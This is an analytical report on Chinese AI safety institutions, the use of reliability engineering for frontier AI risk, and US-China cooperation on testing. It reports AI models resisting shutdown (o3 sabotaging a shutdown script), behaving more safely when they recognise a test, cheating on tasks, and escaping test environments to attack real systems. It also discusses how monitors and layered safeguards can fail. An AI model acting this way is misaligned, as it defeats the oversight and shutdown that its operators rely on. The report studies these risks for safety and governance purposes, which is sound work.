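Late publication matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The 3.6 percent figure is strong evidence of secrecy but only weak evidence that nobody tested. Companies may have tested models privately, and any public chatbot should have gone through the filing tests. The figure also includes models from 2021 and 2022, before any of these promises, so it may understate what companies do now.

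The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported in December that Z.AI and Elon Musk's company xAI had shared more about how they assess risk. Its reviewers still found that companies in general neglected important risks, that their tests had weak validity, and that external reviews were far from independent.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) has three contributors from Z.AI and five from Concordia AI. Z.AI signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu two and a half years earlier, and the framework could help it keep them. Whether it has kept them depends on how it applies the framework to its own releases.

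One explanation for the broken Seoul promises is that Chinese companies see standards as the government's job. The Cognitive Revolution's host suggests that a company might even consider it presumptuous to publish its own. This fits the way TC260 and the CAC work, but it doesn't explain why three companies made the promise. Leaving standards to the government would also leave nobody responsible for thresholds of dangerous capability, because the government has not set any.

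Several people at the World AI Conference offered Asia Society another explanation, that American chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with too little computing power for testing. This is somewhat plausible because long tests of agents need a lot of computing power, although companies that want the restrictions lifted also benefit from the argument. But a chip shortage can't explain why companies don't publish the results they already have. Asia Society's finding that the laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority explains the secrecy better.

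Some companies went further in the autumn of 2026. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, DeepSeek tried to stop agents from cheating on their tasks, and Moonshot decided to limit the hacking ability of its Kimi model.

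## Can reliability methods deal with frontier risk?

When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, it followed an old engineering rule of exposing a few people to a new product before everyone else. Safety and reliability engineers have many such rules, most of them developed for aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. Some of these rules work less well for an AI model that plans its own actions.

### The record in other industries

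Fatal airline accidents per flight have fallen by more than 90 percent since the early 1970s. During that time manufacturers analysed hazards before a new aircraft flew and built backups for critical systems. Independent authorities certified the designs, and pilots reported near misses. Engines and navigation also improved, so it is hard to say how much each practice contributed.

Safety cases have a more mixed record. Britain began to require them on offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found that its writers had missed the main dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe.

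Chinese institutions already apply several of these methods to AI. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on governing AI risks by the think tank CAICT, sets out a cycle of identifying, assessing and responding to risks that is familiar from safety engineering. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), on safety governance in industry, describes layered safeguards in the energy sector. New smart power plants and coal-chemical plants must have AI modules that detect abnormal behaviour while running and can return to an earlier safe state. In some mines, a scheduling model must explain its output, which is then checked against a separate set of safety rules.

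CAICT also works with insurers, who need to know what could trigger a loss, how often losses would occur and how severe they would be. Since September 2026, CAICT and the insurer PICC have taken one company's AI agent through the full risk assessment that comes before a liability policy, according to 凤凰网's *信通院副院长敖立* (2026).

China therefore has industries that are used to being inspected and people who know how to analyse hazards. However, classical reliability methods work best when engineers know how a product can fail, the product and its surroundings change little, failures are roughly independent, and the product behaves the same way in tests as in use. None of these assumptions holds well for advanced AI models.

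### Failures that nobody has listed

Failure mode and effects analysis needs a list of possible failures. For a heater, this list is short and changes little. But CAICT wrote in January 2026 that its report could cover only large-model risks that had already appeared, because new abilities emerge as models grow and nobody can predict them reliably.

Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, concludes that many AI risks have yet to appear. Zeng's team catalogued 176 kinds of harmful human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models, according to 科学网's *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (2026). This doesn't prove Zeng's conclusion, since models may never show some of these behaviours and may develop others that no human has shown.

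People with the relevant expertise could have foreseen some surprising failures. CAICT cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model got around or sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. An engineer who listed only broken components would have missed this possibility. AI researchers had argued for years that a system pursuing a goal might resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task if it is off. The quality of a hazard analysis therefore depends on who takes part, and few reliability engineers work on these questions.

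Engineers can reply that they don't need to predict every cause. A fault tree starts from the harm, and a barrier can stop an action whatever the reason for it. If an agent has no network connection to a bank, it can't empty the bank's accounts, whether it has misunderstood an instruction or is deceiving its owner. Hu Naying, who works on safety governance at CAICT, similarly writes in *AI越界警示* (2026) that telling a model not to go online is no substitute for isolating it from the network.

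This is a good reply for an agent with a narrow job. It is weaker for a general assistant that needs access to email, files and websites to be useful, because every barrier limits what the assistant can do. Barriers can also have undiscovered flaws, and the models best at finding software vulnerabilities are the ones that most need containing.

### A product that keeps changing

A test result applies to one version of a product under stated conditions. In October 2026 Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told a finance forum that models' behaviour changes quickly from version to version, so a one-time assessment is weak evidence of long-term safety. If a developer updates a model every two weeks and a full assessment takes a month, every report will cover a version that customers no longer use.

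The conditions also change, even if the model doesn't. An agent that was safe when it could only read a calendar may be dangerous once somebody connects it to a payment system.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) traces part of the difficulty to the standards. A safety engineer begins by defining what a product is for, who will use it and where. Most standards for managing AI risk were written when an AI system had one such purpose. A general-purpose model has no comparably defined use, since the same model may write poems and control a laboratory robot.

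Current evidence clearly contradicts the assumption of a stable product in a stable setting, but engineers have dealt with milder versions of this problem. An airline that fits a new engine, for example, cannot rely on the old certificate. Hu proposes a similar rule for AI, under which assessors would retest a model after a major update or when it gains a new tool or wider permissions. The main difficulties are cost and speed. Automated tests can run on every version, while slow work by human experts could wait for larger changes, if someone can tell in advance which changes are large. The amount of work that went into a change is a poor guide, because a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

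### Safeguards that fail together

Developers increasingly rely on several layers of protection, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). They might combine training the model to refuse harmful requests with filters on its answers and monitoring for suspicious accounts. Engineers call this defence in depth. Skilled attackers who had ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time.

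Suppose each of three layers misses 10 of every 100 attacks. If the misses are independent, only 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses share a cause that defeats all three layers at once, such as a request written in code that none of them can read. Then:

- attacks that get through because of the shared cause: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent
- attacks that get through by separate misses: 0.09³ = about 0.07 percent
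- total: about 1.07 percent, or nearly 11 in 1,000

The system is almost eleven times weaker than the simple calculation suggests, although each layer performs exactly as well as before.

Reliability engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor, and they estimate it from experience with similar equipment. They usually reduce it by using different kinds of safeguards, such as a mechanical valve behind an electronic one. In AI, a monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may share the agent's blind spots, so a network barrier or a human check adds more protection than a second copy of the model. But nobody has decades of data from which to estimate a beta factor for AI safeguards. An attacker, or an agent looking for a way around an obstacle, will also search for the shared weakness, whereas ordinary equipment wear is not deliberate.

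Failures can be connected across companies too. Ao warned that products increasingly depend on similar base models, so one flaw could cause harm in many industries and regions at once. If 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in any year, and the failures are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If all the companies use one model with a flaw that appears once a century, the average is still ten, but the insurer receives no claims for 99 years and then 1,000 at once. Each company's risk is 1 percent a year in both cases, so a regulator who assessed the companies one by one would miss the difference.

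### Models that recognise a test

CAICT's January 2026 report cites research in which large reasoning models and agents with memory behaved more safely when they recognised a test. This is the most serious of the four problems because engineers would normally discover the others by testing. For example, an assessor cannot use the rule of three to put an upper limit on a model's failure rate in use if the model behaves differently during tests.

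Engineers have seen a similar problem in cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. European regulators responded by also measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose and investigators could find it, whereas AI developers don't deliberately write test recognition into a model and can't remove it by deleting a few lines of code.

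CAICT describes several countermeasures, mostly from Western laboratories. Testers can disguise a test of dangerous abilities as routine work, or give the model misleading clues about whether it is in training, in a test or in use. They can monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. All of these help, but a more capable model may work out that it is being tested, and its written reasoning may not accurately show how it reached an answer.

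It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real system for a test. Hu reports that some models suspected they had reached a real system, decided that it was still part of the test, and carried on. A model that has learned to treat strange situations as tests might do the same with a real power station. Making tests more realistic does not solve this, because the model would then have even less reason to believe that anything is real.

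The best engineering answer is to rely less on tests before release. A barrier that limits what an agent can do works even if the agent behaved well during testing only because somebody was watching. Monitoring after release can catch a change in behaviour, though that may be too late if the failure is catastrophic.

### CAICT's ranking of AI risks

In November 2025, CAICT proposed a method to help engineers with limited money decide which risks to tackle first. According to AI Safety in China, the method ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is.

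| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks that already appear in current systems | High severity, high likelihood |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low severity, high likelihood, mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology |
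| Low | Applications at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of limited scope | Little danger so far |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. CAICT gave loss of control over AGI a lower priority than data leaks because it did not expect such systems soon. It still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

This order is reasonable because companies know how to prevent data leaks and can start today, whereas nobody knows exactly what to build against a system that doesn't exist yet. A list of priorities for action need not be a list of the worst dangers. But research takes time. If good safeguards take five years to develop and the danger arrives in four, a government that starts today will be a year late, and one that waits for the technology to mature will be even later.

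### When the likelihood is uncertain

The effect of the ranking is easier to see with numbers. The following scores, from 1 to 5, are invented.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Data leaks score ten times higher. Part of the gap arises because immature technology is counted twice, once in the maturity score and again in the likelihood score, where it is CAICT's main reason for thinking the event unlikely. Without the maturity score, data leaks score 10 and the event scores 5.

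The larger problem is that the scale stops at 5. A catastrophe could be a million times worse than a data leak, but it scores only two and a half times as high. Suppose an assessor instead estimates the harm in money. Data leaks cost 10 million yuan each and happen 20 times a year, which comes to 200 million yuan a year. Losing control of an AI system would cost 10 trillion yuan, about 7 percent of China's annual economic output and a modest figure for a catastrophe.

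| Annual likelihood of loss of control | Expected harm per year | Compared with data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 million yuan | One-twentieth |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion yuan | 5 times |
| 1 in 100 | 100 billion yuan | 500 times |

The order changes at a likelihood of 1 in 50,000. An assessor who is sure the true likelihood is lower should agree with CAICT, but few people could defend such a precise belief about an event that has never happened.

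If three equally credible experts each choose a different row, the average likelihood is about 1 in 300 and the expected harm is about 34 billion yuan, some 170 times that of the leaks. Without the most worried expert, the expected harm drops to about 500 million yuan, which is still more than that of the leaks. Uncertainty about an extreme harm therefore tends to raise its priority, though the result depends heavily on whom the assessor asks. Multiplying a tiny invented probability by an enormous loss can make a fanciful danger look urgent, so the estimates need some evidence behind them.

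CAICT's own staff acknowledge that the evidence is weak. The January 2026 report states that the probability of AI being used in biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate, and Ao said that general benchmarks and scattered data can't directly support insurance prices.

In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues had AI and human experts analyse real incidents together, then graded the risks of large language models as high, medium or low. They adapted DREAD, a Microsoft scoring method whose criteria include how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. Real incidents are better evidence than guesses, but they can't show how likely something is if it hasn't happened yet. DREAD also suits misuse better than loss of control, which may involve no attacker.

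Another option is to plan for the worst case without agreeing on its probability. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, takes this approach in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), which uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for an AI disaster and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend especially dangerous AI development, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. An emergency power like this has few drawbacks until someone uses it, so it is worth having even if the danger is improbable.

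### Have Chinese officials changed their view?

CAICT's ranking was not the only Chinese view in November 2025, when a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of AI risks that could threaten human survival. Two CAICT employees, Hu Naying and Guo Sumin, contributed to the committee's report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, though contributors don't necessarily agree with every conclusion.

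Official language became more urgent in 2026. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, said that the risk of extreme loss of control was emerging and required "high vigilance" (in translation). Wang, quoted in 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), cited agents that had escaped test environments and attacked real systems. Wang also said that models' new ability to find vulnerabilities had disrupted the traditional approach to security, which relies on patches and fixed rules. Two weeks later, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which lists similar incidents among models' current flaws.

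In October, CAICT's Hu wrote that the think tank had repeated some of these experiments and found that certain frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under particular test conditions. Hu didn't name the models or say how often this happened. Hu cautioned that the incidents didn't prove a general loss of control or show that AI has a will of its own, and that safeguards present in ordinary use had been switched off for some of the tests. Hu still called for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release and a system for reporting incidents.

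How far this departs from the November ranking depends on what "loss of control" means. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. Loss of control has already happened if it means that an agent goes beyond its instructions and its operators fail to stop it in time, but not if it means that humanity permanently loses the ability to correct a superhuman system.

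CAICT gave its low rating to AGI, and neither Hu nor Ao announced a new ranking. But CAICT's method gives high priority to severe risks already seen in current systems, and agents that break into real systems now appear to qualify. The officials have raised their estimate of the near-term danger, even if they still consider the most extreme version remote.

### The same problems in Western practice

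Western developers and researchers borrow from the same engineering tradition. Ziosi and colleagues point to proposals that adapt risk management from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, has proposed safety cases to show that a model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, uses engineering headings such as specification, validation and verification, and treats assessing loss-of-control risk as a separate research subject.

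Reliability methods run into the same difficulties. Ziosi and colleagues, who include Brian Tse of Concordia AI, find that scientists still disagree on basic methods and that some new practices at AI companies conflict with established risk management. In other cases, everyone agrees on what to do but companies don't do it, and only these cases are mainly about willingness.

The US military also ranks hazards by severity and likelihood. Under its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, a catastrophic but "improbable" hazard counts as a medium risk, only slightly higher than CAICT's rating for loss of control.

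Western experts tend to give higher estimates of likelihood. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's answers and can revise their own. The experts estimated that, if current trends continue, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

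A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2 percent a year. With a loss of 100 billion dollars, or roughly 700 billion yuan, the expected harm would be 14 billion yuan a year, 70 times the invented figure for data leaks. People who join a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, so the estimates could be too high, but they are still far above the level at which the ranking changes.

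According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found too little evidence to say when or how AI might become capable of escaping human control.

Some Western companies avoid having to make a forecast by setting capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, ties safeguards to what a model can do rather than to how likely an attack is. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines work similarly, so the idea is available in China, but CAICT's November ranking does not use it. Thresholds still depend on tests, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

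A company can have such a policy and still be unable to control its models. According to the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, none of the companies it graded had a credible plan to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The best grade for existential safety was a D, and Meta got an F, as did DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The leading companies did better on risk assessment, with two Bs and a C+, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each got a D.

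## What cooperation with other countries have these institutions made possible, and what stands in the way?

Chinese and Western engineers face the same problems with frontier risk, and some already work on them together by writing standards, publishing joint reports and meeting outside official channels. The Chinese and American governments resumed talks on AI in 2026, but neither has publicly given the institutes that test models a role in them.

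### What it means to lead an international standard

ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies for industry, have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. An American institute runs the committee's secretariat, and CESI runs the matching committee in China. CESI is therefore one of the few older Chinese institutes that regularly deal with foreign AI experts.

In November 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's report doesn't define "led" or separate finished standards from drafts. In ISO, a country can lead by proposing a project, supplying the expert who edits the text, or chairing the group that discusses it, but it still needs other countries' votes. Two thirds of the participating countries that vote must support a new project. A finished draft fails if more than a quarter of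 all votes are against it, so if 30 countries vote, eight can block it.

The total is good evidence that Chinese experts do a lot of drafting, but weak evidence that other countries have accepted Chinese ideas about safety. Few of the subjects Xinhua names concern frontier risk. The closest is a guideline that China developed with several other countries on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and "poisoned" models. The regulator calls it the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI.

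### Foreign companies in WG9

Cooperation also happens inside China's own committees. The Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Siemens and other foreign companies belong to WG9 and can object to a draft before it takes effect.

Membership doesn't give foreign organizations Chinese test results or give Chinese laboratories access to foreign models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most experience testing frontier models, don't offer their models in mainland China, so they have little commercial reason to join.

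Zhou Bowen's idea that countries might recognise each other's test results was not among the projects known from WG9's first agenda.

### A Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in late 2023. China had no official equivalent, so foreign institutes had to work out whom to approach. In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the American think tank IAPS recommended CAICT for evaluations, Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, and TC260 for standards.

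In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leaders have credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

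Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Tsinghua governance institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) among the members. It does not list CEPREI, Beihang University or TC260 as members.

CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. If the British institute wanted to compare methods for testing hacking ability, the association could introduce it to Shanghai AI Laboratory, but could not order the laboratory to share its tests or require a Chinese company to fix a problem. The loose structure helped the government politically by sparing it from choosing one institute over its rivals. Singer and colleagues also regard the association as a sign that China will discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, the forum it usually prefers.

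As of June 2026, American officials had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, according to Asia Society. These included officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. China was also not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which has since run joint tests.

The British and Chinese foreign ministries held an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The meeting included officials from MIIT and the CAC, which are parent organisations of Chinese AI testers, and from the British science department, which runs the UK's tester, the AI Security Institute.

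In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai for the 13th round of an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that they discussed how to grade AI risks, worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side means by "loss of control". Comparing definitions is useful preparation for official talks because Chinese writing on AI has no settled definition of the term.

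### The World Internet Conference report

The most detailed recent plan for cooperation is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme that produced it. Contributors include the British Standards Institution, the French organisation SaferAI, and CAICT's Wei Kai, who is also a vice-chair of WG9. The list does not include CEPREI, CESI or any American AI developer.

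An assessment based on public information examined how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by the end of August 2026. It warns against treating the results as a ranking.

| Capability | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms and sharing test protocols | 14 |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | 7 |
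| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling how developers and users deploy AI | 5 |

Countries are much better at writing standards together than at warning each other when something goes wrong. The paper recommends that they first exchange test methods and run joint evaluations, and only then "gradually" explore mutual recognition, which is a more cautious route to Zhou's goal. It also proposes common fields for incident reports, specialist contacts in each country, and deadlines for responding.

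The plan leaves out military AI. This makes it easier to agree on, but military AI was one of the main subjects that Chinese and American leaders discussed that month.

China has also built its own forum for cooperation. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. Its purposes include safe AI, but it is too new to have a record on testing.

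### The US–China talks in 2026

The US and Chinese governments first held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, run by diplomats and White House staff. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue lapsed after President Trump took office in 2025. Asia Society mainly blames the lack of institutions with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

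Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points out that this choice of subject avoids direct military and technological rivalry.

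Trade officials took charge of the preparations because, according to Fudan University, they already had a stable channel and met often. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), they discussed AI as well as trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

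Xi visited Washington a few days later. Afterwards, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the White House and the Chinese government that differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government promised it "in November". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement calls it AI. More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious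 enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

More than six weeks later, Bessent told an American audience that the two countries were still building the channel and that work on a new round of dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). It is unclear from his remarks whether officials had already met for the November round.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) sums up the public disagreement in its title. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on one point: humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it does not cover how to test a model.

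AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new limits cover chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The announcements name leaders, trade officials and ministries, but not CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, TC260, CnAISDA or CAISI. Officials may have consulted these five bodies privately, but none of the five has a public role in the dialogue or the incident channel.

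### Testers without authority

Asia Society argues that China and the United States both have an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, CAISI tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI under voluntary agreements, but it can't stop a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. The National Security Agency has more influence, but it is an awkward partner for Chinese engineers because it is an intelligence agency.

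China divides AI testing, regulation and diplomacy among different institutions, which can make it harder to act on another country's findings. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs many of the frontier tests but cannot stop a company from offering a chatbot to the public, as the Cyberspace Administration of China can. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks but lacks the technical staff to assess a model. If American testers found that a Chinese model could attack power grids, a Chinese diplomat might not understand the result, and a Chinese tester who did could not order the company to act.

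The obvious solution is to send both kinds of people. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Tsinghua University's security research centre, proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She also proposes that the relevant agencies appoint emergency contacts, which is simpler than building a full crisis system at once. WG9 would be a sensible place to look for members because it already brings Chinese testers together with officials from the police and the national cyber emergency team. The gap explains slow progress well, but it does not make cooperation impossible.

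### Defence ties and the Entity List

Several Chinese reliability and safety engineering organisations are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. American exporters need a licence to send listed organisations any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and officials often refuse to grant one.

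| Organisation | Connection with AI safety or reliability | Year added |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang University | First-named drafter of a reliability standard for AI systems | 2001 |
| National University of Defense Technology | Study of AI vision under vibration | 2015 |
| Zhipu, now Z.AI | Risk framework for open-weight models | 2025 |
| BAAI | Member of CnAISDA | 2025 |

The Commerce Department added BAAI to the list in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, although Asia Society attributes the listing to the Biden administration. The listing does not cover CnAISDA's other members, but a foreign partner would still need to check each organisation separately because the department often changes the list.

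An organisation can also have defence ties without being listed. Singer and colleagues report that CCID, an MIIT think tank and CnAISDA member, offers testing services to the military industry. CEPREI also has old links with defence. These ties make the classical reliability institutes harder for American laboratories to work with than Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, even though preventing machine failures sounds like less sensitive work.

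A listing still permits some contact. Export rules generally don't cover published research, and in 2022 the Commerce Department allowed companies to share some less sensitive technology with listed organisations for standards work. Americans can therefore discuss a public test method with Beihang's engineers in an ISO meeting, but they would need much more legal advice before giving them unpublished software for running the test. This makes cooperation on standards more practical than joint laboratory work.

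### Tests that include political content

GB/T 45654, China's main test for chatbots, counts political answers and other risks towards the same pass mark. An American regulator could learn little about safety from the overall score, because a model might have lost marks by criticising the Chinese government.

The American side has political aims too. In May, according to Fudan University, Bessent said that the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI practices and then spread them around the world. Neither side has much reason to accept the other's values in a shared test.

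Testers can avoid much of this by reporting each risk separately. The two countries could then compare results on malware, pathogens and resistance to shutdown, while each keeps its own rules on political speech. Testers with different political views can still agree on whether a model disabled its shutdown script. Separate reporting wouldn't work for every subject, since the countries might disagree about what counts as terrorism or disinformation.

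### Secrecy about dangerous abilities

A good test of whether a model can help make a virus more contagious needs correct answers to grade against, and those answers are themselves dangerous. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that learning how to test for a capability may also help a developer build it. The US government keeps its newest tests secret. Under the June 2026 executive order, security agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities.

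Testers can share a method without sharing the test questions. They could explain how they choose experts, how many attempts they give a model, and how they check whether it is deliberately performing badly. For example, American nuclear laboratories have examined Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024 and helped the company develop a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. According to Asia Society, they are sharing the method behind the filter with other developers through an industry group.

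Sheehan also thinks sharing would directly benefit the United States by improving Chinese tests, since a dangerous model released in China could harm Americans. In May 2026, Sheehan judged that Chinese developers did far less testing for frontier risks than American developers, partly because Chinese rules already required so much other testing.

Analysts disagree about where cooperation should begin. Xiao recommends cyberattacks and biological misuse. Asia Society considers biological and nuclear risks more promising, because neither government wants knowledge of either to reach third parties. It considers cyber cooperation especially sensitive because of Chinese hacking of American infrastructure. Tests for biological risks look easier to exchange than tests for cyber risks. Xiao's cyber proposals, such as a voluntary list of infrastructure that neither side should attack with AI, are more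 modest and would not require either government to reveal its tools.

### Distrust of shared standards

Americans may suspect that a standard written largely by Chinese experts would favour Chinese companies. According to Asia Society, some Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess it properly, and officials in Washington can interpret this as an attempt to obtain American technology. Chinese officials, for their part, see American developers working closely with security agencies.

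Xiao writes that the suspicion has spread to ordinary products. Alibaba banned its employees from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported a "backdoor" in it. The Trump administration has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters.

These are stronger reasons to distrust a foreign test result than to reject a foreign test method. Anyone can read a published method, try it and check it for bias, but a result depends on whether the laboratory followed the method honestly, which an outsider can't learn from reading a standard.

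### Three proposals compared

The proposals below require increasing amounts of trust.

| Proposal | What both sides would reveal | What the United States would gain | What China would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident categories | What kinds of failure they have had | Early warning of accidents with Chinese models | Early warning of accidents with American models |
| Joint test methods | How they test, including some weaknesses | Better testing of Chinese models | Experience from laboratories that do more frontier testing |
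| Mutual recognition | Laboratory records and quality checks | Easier access to the Chinese market for its companies | More foreign trust in Chinese products |

Shared incident categories are the best place to start because the planned channel needs them. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and copied itself to a server in Shanghai, the Chinese operator might think that the US government was attacking. A short standard report could state which system was involved, what it did, whether anyone had contained it and how severe the harm was. The World Internet Conference proposes similar fields and points to a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a model.

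The same report defines an "AI incident" as an event that causes consequences such as injury or property loss. Like China's own incident grades, this definition could leave out an escape that engineers stop in time. The report proposes sharing near misses separately, and the US–China channel should cover them from the beginning. The channel would still be limited, because a government can only pass on what its companies admit.

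Open-weight models offer an easy first project for joint test methods, because laboratories in both countries can download the same model without asking for access. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each ask the same model 400 questions drawn at random from a shared bank. The American laboratory counts 12 dangerous answers (3 percent), and the Chinese laboratory counts 36 (9 percent). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons, so the two teams would look for differences in their settings, languages or grading. They would learn how reliable their methods are without either having to reveal a secret model. The shared questions would have to concern fairly harmless tasks, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them.

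China and the United States both take part in an international scheme in which certification bodies accept each other's test reports for many electrical products, so manufacturers need not repeat every test in every country. Such a scheme may be harder to extend to AI, because a model may change after an update or behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, whereas a heater tested in Guangzhou should behave the same way in Chicago.

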